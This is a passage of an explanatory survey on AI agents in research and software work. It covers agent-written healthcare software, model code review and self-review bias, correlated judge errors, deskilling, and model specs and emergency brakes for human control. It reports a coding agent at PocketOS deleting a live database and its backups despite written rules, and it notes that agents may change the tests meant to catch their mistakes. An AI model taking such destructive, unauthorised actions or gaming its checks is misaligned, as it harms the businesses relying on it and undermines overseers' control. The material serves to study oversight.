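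Gong and colleagues recommend using the models only to sort submissions, with people judging the uncertain cases. On the tenth of pitches where the models were most confident, they were right 94.6% of the time, averaged across the eight fields. Sorting this way would save editors a lot of time, but it wouldn't protect an unusual idea, because a model can correctly predict, with high confidence, that a field would reject it.

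Citation records have different faults. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes training one model to predict which of two papers has more citations, then using its predictions to reward a second model for proposing ideas likely to be highly cited. Gong and colleagues object that citations take years to accumulate and depend on the authors' connections and the journal's prestige. The second model would therefore learn to propose ideas that tend to become popular, even when they are popular for reasons other than quality.

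In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents read the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the team compared with papers from 2026. The proposals matched the ideas in those papers only 18% as well as the papers matched one another. The agents often chose the same problems as researchers but seldom the same approaches.

Zhong and colleagues had experts review AI agents' proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals with no human counterpart did worst. The experts therefore considered the agents' unconventional choices mostly weak, though they may share their field's blind spots and overlook opportunities that everyone else has missed. Several of the models were also small and cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so stronger models may do better.

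### Is research judgement an ordinary capability?

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark suggest that research taste "might be just another AI capability" that models lack at first and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Part of their evidence is that newer models gave better advice at the 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. They concede that more data and computing power may not produce a great researcher's judgement, but they think progress is unlikely to stall for this reason. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark sees a more than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

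Favaro and Clark also argue that taste may matter less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models are already good at this. If people spent their time only on choosing directions, each of them could steer far more work than before. This argument may be right that each experiment needs less judgement, but it doesn't show that models will acquire any.

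Others expect self-improving AI to take longer. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Arun Rao of UCLA, who thinks "it will be a longer journey than Anthropic expects", and Matthew Barnett of the company Mechanize, who points to shortages of data and computing power. Both were talking about self-improvement as a whole, so their remarks are only indirectly relevant to research judgement.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) provides more direct evidence for the sceptics. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use to write a paper on each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

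The agents did all the engineering and proposed research directions much like the authors' own, but soon dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Although they had been given a good question, they couldn't tell when they had answered it. Automated reviewers told them repeatedly that the papers weren't good enough, but the agents responded by adding caveats and finished with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

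Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that agents had written them. But a run with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in almost all the same ways. Newer models may have improved on this, as they have on much else since the summer.

Gong and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They expect general progress to do little to improve this kind of judgement, because a model can't learn a field's standards without training on its decisions. GPT-5.5 scored only 27.1% on the management pitches, and more reasoning didn't improve its results across the eight fields. If they are right, models can learn research judgement, but someone has to supply a record of the field's decisions, and a new field doesn't have one.

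The disagreement depends largely on whether judgement that models learn on problems with a score carries over to problems without one. The evidence so far gives some reason to doubt that it does. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human attempts when the problem and the score were fixed. But it was also one of the six models in Kanke's study, and as a group their top choices were not clearly better than the ideas they had written down first. This could mean that the skill doesn't carry over, or only that the three models judging the results couldn't tell which experiments were most valuable. Jokes and riddles don't help much with this question, since people mostly agree on whether an explanation of a joke is right.

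Current practice at AI companies doesn't settle the matter either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people there still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. But a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, and a company may have people choose the direction even if its agents could choose well. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028.

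Kanke proposes a more informative test, in which an agent divides a fixed research budget among its own ideas, revises the plan after the first results, and competes with human researchers who have the same budget. Bad choices would at least leave the agent with less to spend on better ideas. Somebody would still have to judge which results were worth the budget spent on them, and experts might not agree. The researchers in TASTE often disagreed about which proposals were better, even after discussing them in pairs.

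## A healthcare platform where agents also did the reviewing

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used coding agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice. The platform supports note-taking, scheduling and payroll, and handles access control, backups and audits in the background. She could not have written it alone, and she had to judge the agents' work even though she could not realistically check it by reading all the code.

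Ferris and Bonilla interviewed this operator in June and August 2026 and compared her account with six months of project records, such as decision logs, audit reports and incident records. They wanted to know where humans kept control once agents did the building and much of the reviewing, and how well the reviewing worked. The workflow had grown by trial and error, as failures prompted new checks.

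### From request to release

Suppose the operator wants the scheduling page to show which appointments still need notes. The request is invented, but it would go through the steps that Ferris and Bonilla describe:

1. Each session starts fresh, so the coding agent rereads the project's rulebook, the lists of current tasks and known problems, and the reusable skill files.
2. The operator describes the feature. The agent proposes an approach, and she approves or revises it before the agent writes any code.
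3. The agent writes the code, which must pass the project's tests.
4. A separate agent reviews the change without access to the conversation in which the first agent wrote it, as the reviewers at Groth's company do.
5. The change goes to staging, a private copy of the platform, where the operator tries the page herself.
6. If the page works as she intended, she approves the release. No change reaches the live platform without her approval.
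7. At the end of the session, agents can propose lessons for later work, and she decides which to keep.

She could also order a wider audit, not tied to any one change, in which new agents searched parts of the system and its records for problems the usual reviews had missed. For difficult decisions, she had a "council" of Claude, Gemini and GPT models answer the same question without seeing one another's replies. Each gave a recommendation with its reasons and risks, and she made the decision.

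When someone confirmed a fault, the agent fixed it, searched the rest of the code for similar faults and, where appropriate, added a test so that the fault couldn't return unnoticed.

### What the operator kept

The operator never delegated decisions about which lessons became permanent and what entered production, the live version of the platform. Both decisions have lasting effects. A bad lesson in the rulebook affects every later session, unlike a bad suggestion in one session, which does little harm if nobody acts on it.

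The platform's skills were therefore curated in the sense that a person approved them, even when an agent had written the text. But she may have had little basis for judging a purely technical lesson, since she could tell whether the explanation made sense to her but not necessarily whether it was true.

She exercised control at a few points instead of watching each step, which was probably sensible given that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions. She kept the authority to decide what the practice would run, even though the agents knew much more about software than she did.

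Ferris and Bonilla compare her position with that of programmers after 1957, when the FORTRAN compiler began to translate readable programs into machine instructions. Checking each instruction by hand became less practical, so people came to rely on proofs, standard test suites and, later, random tests of compilers. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge that the comparison is limited. Unlike a compiler, which translates by fixed rules, a coding agent has to guess what its user meant and may change the tests that are supposed to catch its mistakes.

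The operator needed to know what each reviewer or test had looked at, what its result could prove, and what would happen as a consequence. This also turned out to be difficult, even though she did not need to understand every choice in the code.

### Checks that gave false reassurance

Staging worked well for anything the operator could see. She could open the scheduling page and check whether it did what she wanted. But she couldn't see whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished, so she depended on reports from other software, and the clearest failures occurred in those cases.

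Several monitors for the platform's backups checked that intermediate events had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. For example, a monitor might confirm that a backup job started every night even if the job produced only damaged files. A better check would restore a backup and open it.

An audit also stopped running without producing an error. With no problems being reported, the operator might have assumed there were none, even though the audit was no longer checking.

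Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that returned a result, so missing checks disappeared from the total. Suppose there are 100 checks, of which 10 never run and 88 of the other 90 pass:

reported pass rate = 88 / 90 ≈ 98%

confirmed pass rate = 88 / 100 = 88%

The 98% figure would be right if the ten missing checks had all passed, but nobody knows whether they did. If one of the two failing checks also stopped running, the reported rate would rise to 88/89, or about 99%, even though nothing on the platform had improved.

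The most consequential failure involved a monitor that could act on its own conclusions. It mistook legitimate long-running work for a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the service. For example, a monitor that restarts any job lasting more than ten minutes would prevent a fifteen-minute payroll run from ever finishing. The mistake would have done little harm if the monitor had only reported its conclusion to the operator.

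These failures led to rules she could write down for later projects: test the outcome itself, show how many checks did not run, and don't let a monitor act on a doubtful result. So this part of directing can become a skill, but she learned what to put in it from the failures.

She also learned to check the tests themselves. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told Ferris and Bonilla. She had failures recreated on purpose to confirm that the tests would catch them. The developer at the online shop could do this by removing the billing address check again in a copy of the code and running her new fraud test. If the test still passes, it doesn't detect the missing check.

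Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four outside references: two lists of common security risks from the OWASP Foundation, a list of common software weaknesses, and the relevant parts of the US rule on protecting electronic health information. The project had not used these references to develop its checks. The existing checks covered 69 of the 84 items, or 82%.

That is a good result for someone who could not review the code, but it doesn't show that the platform was secure. Some of the 15 uncovered items could be serious. "Covered" means only that a check addressed the item, and some of the platform's checks had turned out to measure the wrong thing. The references are public, so the models had probably seen them in training, which makes the result weaker evidence that the operator's method would find risks nobody has listed.

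The case involves one operator and one platform, with no comparison group, so we can't tell whether her workflow led to fewer faults than a simpler one. She also helped create the platform and its controls, which may have made her account too favourable. The failures she reports are more convincing than the successes, because she had little reason to invent failures and one case is enough to show that they can happen.

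### How well agents review code

Larger companies also use agents as reviewers. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes to the company's code before they can merge. The company estimates that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

Those bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so catching a third of them would be a substantial improvement, though about two thirds would still have reached users. Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer flags correct code.

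False alarms can be a serious problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites an experiment by Mahmud in which 12 current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

Suppose 10 of 100 changes are faulty and a reviewer catches all 10. If it also rejects 59% of the other 90, it raises 53 false alarms, so about five in six of its objections are wrong. If it rejected only 2% of them, it would raise about two false alarms. An experienced engineer can read the code and dismiss a bad objection, but the healthcare operator would have had to ask another agent whether the objection was valid.

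The miss rate in Mahmud's experiment was much lower than Anthropic's one third, but the tasks were very different. A reviewer can examine a small hardware module on its own, while a fault in a live service may depend on how several parts behave together. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that model judges give too much credit for clean structure, good names and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that appear only when the code runs. This bias could lead a judge to overrate a neat repair that removes a fraud check.

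A reviewer that can change code can also make it worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and review their own or each other's work. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, then submitted a final program without running any code. The table shows how many final programs passed hidden tests.

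| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it fixed 26 that had failed and broke 5 that worked. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's, it fixed 3 and broke 13. Xiang and colleagues read some of these cases and found that harmful reviews tended to throw out a sound approach and start over, while helpful ones repaired a single flaw.

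The best result in the table came from Claude working without a reviewer, so adding a reviewer isn't always worthwhile. Claude reviewing its own work, the setup closest to the healthcare platform's, fixed three solutions and broke three. But these were short programs, newer models may review better, and a reviewer that could run the code would probably have broken fewer solutions. The instructions also didn't include a separate step for the reviewer to decide whether to intervene. As with the monitor that disrupted the healthcare service, some of the damage came from letting a fallible reviewer act directly on its judgement.

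### Models reviewing their own work

The operator's reviewers were Claude models, like the agent that wrote the code, but they started without its conversation history. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether starting fresh matters. Models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The software project's own tests then showed which patches worked.

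When a model saw each patch in a new conversation, it rated a working patch higher than a broken one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. GPT-5 mainly overrated its broken patches.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a related weakness in 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier output, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

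blind spot = 1 − (success with its own error / success with the user's error)

The average blind spot was 64.5%. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own output. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, so the models were often able to correct themselves but didn't do so without the prompt.

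But a fresh start doesn't solve the whole problem. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct. When these errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only about 4% to 11% of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) likewise found little benefit from a fresh session alone. The test used 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Reviewing them in a new session gave an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% in the original session, a difference that could easily be chance. The fresh start may have helped less than in Khullar and colleagues' study because Song's reviewers had to find and describe particular errors, not just give each patch a single rating.

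Adding a different model looked more promising. One fresh review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, another company's model, together found 56.7% of the planted errors, against 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Song also excluded one run of 30 sessions because the records might not have been unedited model output, and could not fully verify the other Claude records.

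### When several models make the same mistake

The operator's council used models from three companies, but their opinions may not have been independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

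Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much information a group of model judges provides. Their formula uses the number of judges, n, and the average correlation between their errors, ρ:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges count as three independent judges if the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and as one if they always err together and ρ is 1. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies to a prompt. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three counted as 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgements from smaller open models, with a correlation of about 0.21, counted as about 3.5 independent judgements.

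The healthcare operator should therefore have given her council's agreement less weight than agreement among three unrelated experts. But she used the council for more than counting votes, and an answer was useful if it raised a risk the other two models had missed, however often the three agreed on other matters. Hossain and colleagues also tested judgements of replies, not decisions about software design, so the figure of 1.4 may not apply to her council.

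More independence doesn't always give better decisions either. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the vote of GPT-5.6, Claude and Grok.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they all lack the same fact, such as the purpose of the shop's billing address check. Using a model from another company would not supply that fact.

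### Written and enforced limits

Besides having the agents' work reviewed, the operator set two kinds of limits meant to prevent certain actions entirely. One was a rulebook for how the agents should work. The other was the platform's architecture and its file and folder permissions, which kept production data out of the agents' reach. A coding agent that misunderstood the rulebook could still damage the staging copy, but it couldn't open patients' live records.

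Claude Code has the same two kinds. Anthropic describes its project instruction files as "context rather than enforced configuration", while permission rules in the harness can block a whole tool or only certain uses of it. Claude normally never sees a tool that is blocked entirely.

The difference mattered at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs the bookings, payments and customer records of car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment. It deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

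PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Jer Crane, recounts that he asked the agent for an explanation and it listed the rules it had broken. An agent's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, but by Crane's account the rules it cited were consistent with the project's and Cursor's. One of them, as the agent quoted it, forbade irreversible version-control commands unless the user asked for them. The intent of that rule plainly covers deleting a database, but its wording doesn't mention databases. A written limit works only if the model recognizes that it applies and then follows it. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

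Customers were arriving the next morning to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping his clients rebuild newer bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

The hosting company, Railway, later recovered PocketOS's data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that the recovery was apparently complete and that Crane announced it on 27 April. The lasting damage was therefore much smaller than his first account suggested. The agent's instructions played no part in the recovery, which was possible because Railway kept copies elsewhere.

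Railway also changed its system so that these deletions take effect only after 48 hours. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the company's general approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast. The delay works whether or not an agent has read the rules, and it protects against careless people too. It gives people time to notice the mistake, which nobody could have done in nine seconds.

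PocketOS's agent and the healthcare platform's agents both worked in staging. The healthcare operator's permissions kept her agents from accessing production data, while PocketOS's agent could affect the live system. Yet the healthcare operator had given a monitor enough power to disrupt her service, so even someone who enforces limits carefully can overlook software she thinks of as a safeguard.

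Enforced limits work best when a program can detect the forbidden action. The shop's harness could stop an agent from issuing refunds or editing files outside the checkout folder. A rule like "don't weaken our protection against fraud" would be much harder to enforce, because deciding whether a change does that takes judgement. Now that the developer knows the billing address check needs protecting, she could move it into a separate file and have the harness require her approval before any agent edits it.

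## What people lose when they stop directing

Requiring the developer's approval protects the billing address check only as long as she knows what the check is for. She knows because she has worked on the checkout herself. A successor who had only directed agents might approve removing the check.

### Understanding the code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand a program after an agent has written most of it. They asked 54 computer science students to build "zic-zac-zoe", a version of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Each player places two symbols per turn and wins by filling a row or column.

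Half of the students, chosen at random, had a coding agent that edited their files directly. The other half had a chatbot that had no access to their code and gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write the game themselves. All the students had 50 minutes, and none knew they would be asked questions about the code afterward.

The students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code, seeing only the excerpts in the questions.

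| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
|---|---|---|
| Which functions and page elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% |

Guessing between two snippets would be right 50% of the time, so the agent group could barely recognise their own programs. The gap in understanding what a snippet is for matters more for directing. The developer at the shop doesn't need to remember every line of the checkout code, but she won't object to a missing check if she never knew what it did.

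The two groups did equally well at predicting the effect of a change. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that people who use agents still understand how the website behaves. The questions don't look too easy, since the chatbot group got a quarter of them wrong, a larger share than for any other type of question. So people may still understand a program's behavior fairly well while losing track of how the program produces it.

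Next, the students had 20 minutes to extend their own games with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. This time everyone had only the chatbot. Balepur and colleagues estimate that having used the agent earlier raised a student's score by 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −16.3 to 23.9. The advantage had shrunk to something indistinguishable from zero, although the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable gain or loss. Their statistical model divides the estimate into parts:

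better starting code (+17.7) + weaker understanding (−20.4) + other effects (+6.5) = +3.8 points

The agent gave the students a better program to extend, but they understood it less well, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Separating these effects is less certain than comparing the groups, because Balepur and colleagues could randomly assign the tools but not the students' understanding. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, now an old model. A newer one would probably write better starting code and might give the students even less reason to read it.

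Students who reviewed the agent's work more carefully understood more of it. The seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes let changes through by sending the next prompt averaged 62%. The careful reviewers already knew more about web programming, but the pattern remained after adjusting for this. Even the careful reviewers scored lower on average than the students who had written the code. With so few people, these figures are only suggestive, but they give some reason to doubt that people can learn a program as fully by reviewing it as by writing it.

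These differences did not show in the finished games. In the chatbot group, students who knew more about web programming built better games. In the agent group, weaker students' games were as good as stronger students' games, although the stronger students still understood more. An employer who looked only at the finished work would have trouble telling who could be trusted to review it.

Students who had used the agent reported understanding their code less well, and in both groups, students' ratings of their own understanding tended to match their test scores. They still preferred the agent, and one asked why anyone should learn all this "when the AI can build it out for you".

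### Practice for emergencies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to handle abnormal conditions. But operators stay in practice by doing the routine work. When something goes wrong, a person who has hardly touched the controls for months has to take over a process in an unusual state, which takes more skill than running it normally.

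The early operators of an automated plant can get by on skills from their years of manual work, but their successors never get to build those skills. The developer at the shop is in the early group. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most successful systems may need the most operator training, because the operators so rarely have to step in.

The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* applies Bainbridge's argument to office work in which agents do the job and a person watches in case they fail. The comparison is reasonable, but Balepur and colleagues' experiment doesn't test it directly. Bainbridge was concerned with skills that people had and then lost, whereas the students in the experiment never learned a particular program. A session of about two hours is also too short to show how a developer's skills change over years.

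The obvious remedy is for the developer to practice, either by repairing one fault a month by hand or by rehearsing a failure in a copy of the shop's system. This would use up some of the time that the agents save, and she would need to keep doing it even when it seemed pointless, because her skills would fade most during a long run without failures.

### Whether an agent is like a compiler

The best reply is that people don't need to understand a layer of technology once it is reliable. Few programmers can read the machine instructions that a compiler produces, and most never need to. If agents become as dependable as compilers, forgetting how the checkout code works might matter just as little.

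Greater reliability can make up for lost understanding, but only if the number of failures falls by a larger factor than the time needed to handle each one rises. Suppose the shop's agent fails 50 times a year in ways that need a person, and the developer, who knows the code well, spends an hour on each failure, or 50 hours in total. A better agent fails only twice a year, but by then she has forgotten the code and needs 20 hours per failure. That is 40 hours in total, still slightly less than before. If she needed 30 hours per failure, she would spend 60 hours a year, more than she did with the less reliable agent.

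Compilers pass this test easily because they rarely fail, and specialists repair them when they do. Agents may also pass it for many kinds of fault, particularly if a second agent can help diagnose the first one's mistakes. The students' second task put agents at a disadvantage by taking away a tool that people normally keep. Balepur and colleagues defend the restriction by pointing to outages, confidential work, and the need to explain code to others.

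The comparison has a deeper problem, though, because an agent, unlike a compiler, has to guess what its user meant. The developer who asked the agent to make foreign cards work didn't say what should happen to the billing address check, so somebody who knows what the code is for has to judge the agent's guess. Even when an agent is reliable, then, it is riskier to forget why a check is there than to forget how it works.

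### Why instructions run out

The shop could try to solve this by writing down the purpose of every check. Economists and lawyers have long studied why contracts never cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this research to AI by comparing the goal a designer gives an AI system to a contract between an employer and an employee. Both reward something different from what people value, and neither specifies the right behaviour in every situation.

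Some situations are too unlikely to be worth describing, and others don't occur to anyone in advance. Even the foreseeable situations multiply quickly. If the right way to handle a payment depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the card is foreign and whether the customer is new, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With 20 facts, there are more than a million. General rules cover most combinations, but any rule short enough to write will fit some badly.

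Human contracts work despite their gaps because outside structures, such as courts, professional standards and social norms, help fill them. A contractor hired to repair the payment page would probably leave the fraud check in place even if the contract didn't mention it, because she knows what such checks are for and that her client would object if it were removed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call for research on AI that can use this outside structure to interpret incomplete instructions, as people do. Current models can already fill many gaps sensibly because they were trained on a lot of text about fraud and professional standards, but they are less likely to account for an unwritten fact about a particular shop.

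Somebody also has to make the decisions that the contract leaves open. Economists call the right to make them a residual right of control, and in a human contract it often goes to whoever owns the business or the equipment. The shop's owners formally hold this right, but the agent exercises it first, because it has to do something about the fraud check before anyone else knows there is a decision to make. The owners get the right back only if a person looks at the result and can still reverse it.

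### Finding out what one wants

The developer would have answered at once if the agent had asked whether it could remove the fraud check. She had a preference but hadn't thought to state it. People also form new preferences. Suppose she asks for a checkout with fewer steps, and the agent puts everything on one page. She then realises that customers no longer see the delivery cost before entering their card details, and she dislikes this. Her skill file couldn't have contained that preference, because she had never had to choose between a short checkout and an early delivery price.

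A skill file records what a developer wanted when she wrote it. If agents both build pages and review them against the file, they can keep producing pages that satisfy her old preferences, and she never sees a page that would have changed her mind.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, only 5% of interruptions came from users who had changed their requirements, which suggests that people seldom change their minds while an agent is working. But that figure leaves out everything they notice when they look at the finished work.

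An agent could reduce the loss by learning its principal's preferences and asking when it is unsure. This works well for preferences like the one about the fraud check, provided the agent recognizes which ones it doesn't know. Suppose a job leaves 40 choices open and the agent predicts each of the developer's answers with 95% accuracy. It will get two wrong on average, and if its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of getting all 40 right. Asking about the five choices it is least sure of would catch only the mistakes among those five, so a wrong guess it was confident in would go through unchecked.

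Asking is less useful when the developer has no answer yet. If she hasn't seen the page, she might give a careless "no" to "Would you mind if the delivery cost appeared later?" The agent can do better by building two or three versions and showing them to her. Trying out a page used to take days of work. Agents can draft one quickly, so people may discover more of what they want than they could before. But the agent's choice of drafts may steer her without her noticing, as the agents' preferences steered most of the analysts in Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's trial.

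OpenAI addresses this problem in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October revision about a user who is about to send an angry email. If the model predicts that the user will regret sending it, the model can raise this and help the user reflect. But even a confident prediction of what the user will choose doesn't count as the user's choice.

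This is a sensible rule even if the model predicts very well, because the user may need to think before there is an answer to predict. It also gives an agent a reason to consult someone whose answer it can guess, which the formula for the value of a computation did not. But the rule will be hard to follow in long automated runs. An agent that works on the checkout all night has to act on hundreds of predictions about what the developer wants, and it can't ask her about all of them in the morning.

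### Who answers for a decision

Suppose an agent takes over the shop's refund decisions and makes them more fairly than the staff did. It will still sometimes refuse a customer who deserved a refund. The shop then owes that customer a reason and perhaps some money, and may have to change its policy. The agent can produce an explanation and revise its own skill file, but it can't pay compensation, and it has nothing to lose if it is wrong. At PocketOS, the founder had to face his clients after an agent deleted the database.

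People can be responsible for an agent's decisions without making each one. Companies already answer for the actions of their employees and machines. If a shop's fraud software rejects an honest customer, the shop has to deal with the complaint, even though nobody there approved the rejection. Its owners could likewise let an agent decide refunds up to $100 and accept responsibility for the results in advance.

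The arrangement works best when whoever answers for the agent can also restrain it, as the owners can by lowering the limit or switching the agent off. Making the developer answer for every refund would be much less fair if she had a few seconds to approve each one and could not change the rules. She would take the blame for decisions she had not really made, and the owners might learn little about what went wrong.

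OpenAI and Microsoft both published positions on human authority in autumn 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that more capable models need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. In March, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had explained that OpenAI's models follow a chain of command and should not pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative.

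Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a chain in which OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A model can therefore have wide discretion over how to do a job without being entitled to decide what the job is.

Mowshowitz reports several rules that are especially relevant to agents. A model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should flag its disagreements instead of acting on them. It also should not get around a restriction by handing the forbidden action to another agent, which matters for orchestrators. However, OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and reporting side effects to a level where the user can override it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he mentions Claude Opus's assessment that it makes no practical difference.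 The removal of the fraud check at the shop was a side effect of this kind.

In September, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the models it develops from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Under the draft, models must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

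That last requirement would have helped at the shop. An agent that followed it, along with a rule against weakening security checks, would have reported that it couldn't get the foreign card through. The payment page would have stayed broken for another day, and the developer would have had a decision that was clearly hers to make. But the code of conduct is still a draft. Woollacott (2026) notes in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the company is asking for feedback on it, so there is no evidence yet about how well models trained on it behave.

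### Stopping a model in the middle of a task

Both documents describe how a model ought to behave. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to be able to keep control even if a model doesn't behave that way. In an article on X in October, he argued that companies should treat advanced models like powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or fall under an attacker's influence without being malicious. Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* that Nadella's central demand is an "emergency brake" that would let someone with authority halt a model partway through its work.

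Nadella also wants to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". A company using a model would decide what the model can access and do, and would enforce those limits in software outside the model. No model would check its own work, and every meaningful action would leave a human-readable record that nobody can alter. The company would remain responsible regardless of the model maker's assurances.

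This answer makes clear who is accountable, and it fits what happened at PocketOS, where written rules failed and a delay built into the hosting service would have helped. It is also convenient for Microsoft, which supplies models to other companies and sells software for managing access and keeping logs. A company that can't inspect a model's training may reasonably think the maker should share responsibility when the model misbehaves.

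The emergency brake has practical limits as well. PocketOS's agent took nine seconds to delete the database, so a person with a stop button would almost certainly have been too late. Stopping an agent halfway can also do damage. If the shop's agent is moving customer records from one table to another, a sudden halt could leave some of them in neither. A useful brake therefore needs a way to restore the earlier state, such as Shepherd's rewind function, and a delay before any irreversible action.

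Someone also has to know when to stop the agent. If the developer sees it deleting customer records, she has to judge quickly whether this is part of the repair or a serious mistake. Readable logs would help, but if she has never worked with those tables herself, she is like Bainbridge's plant operator, who has full authority to intervene but little idea what to do.
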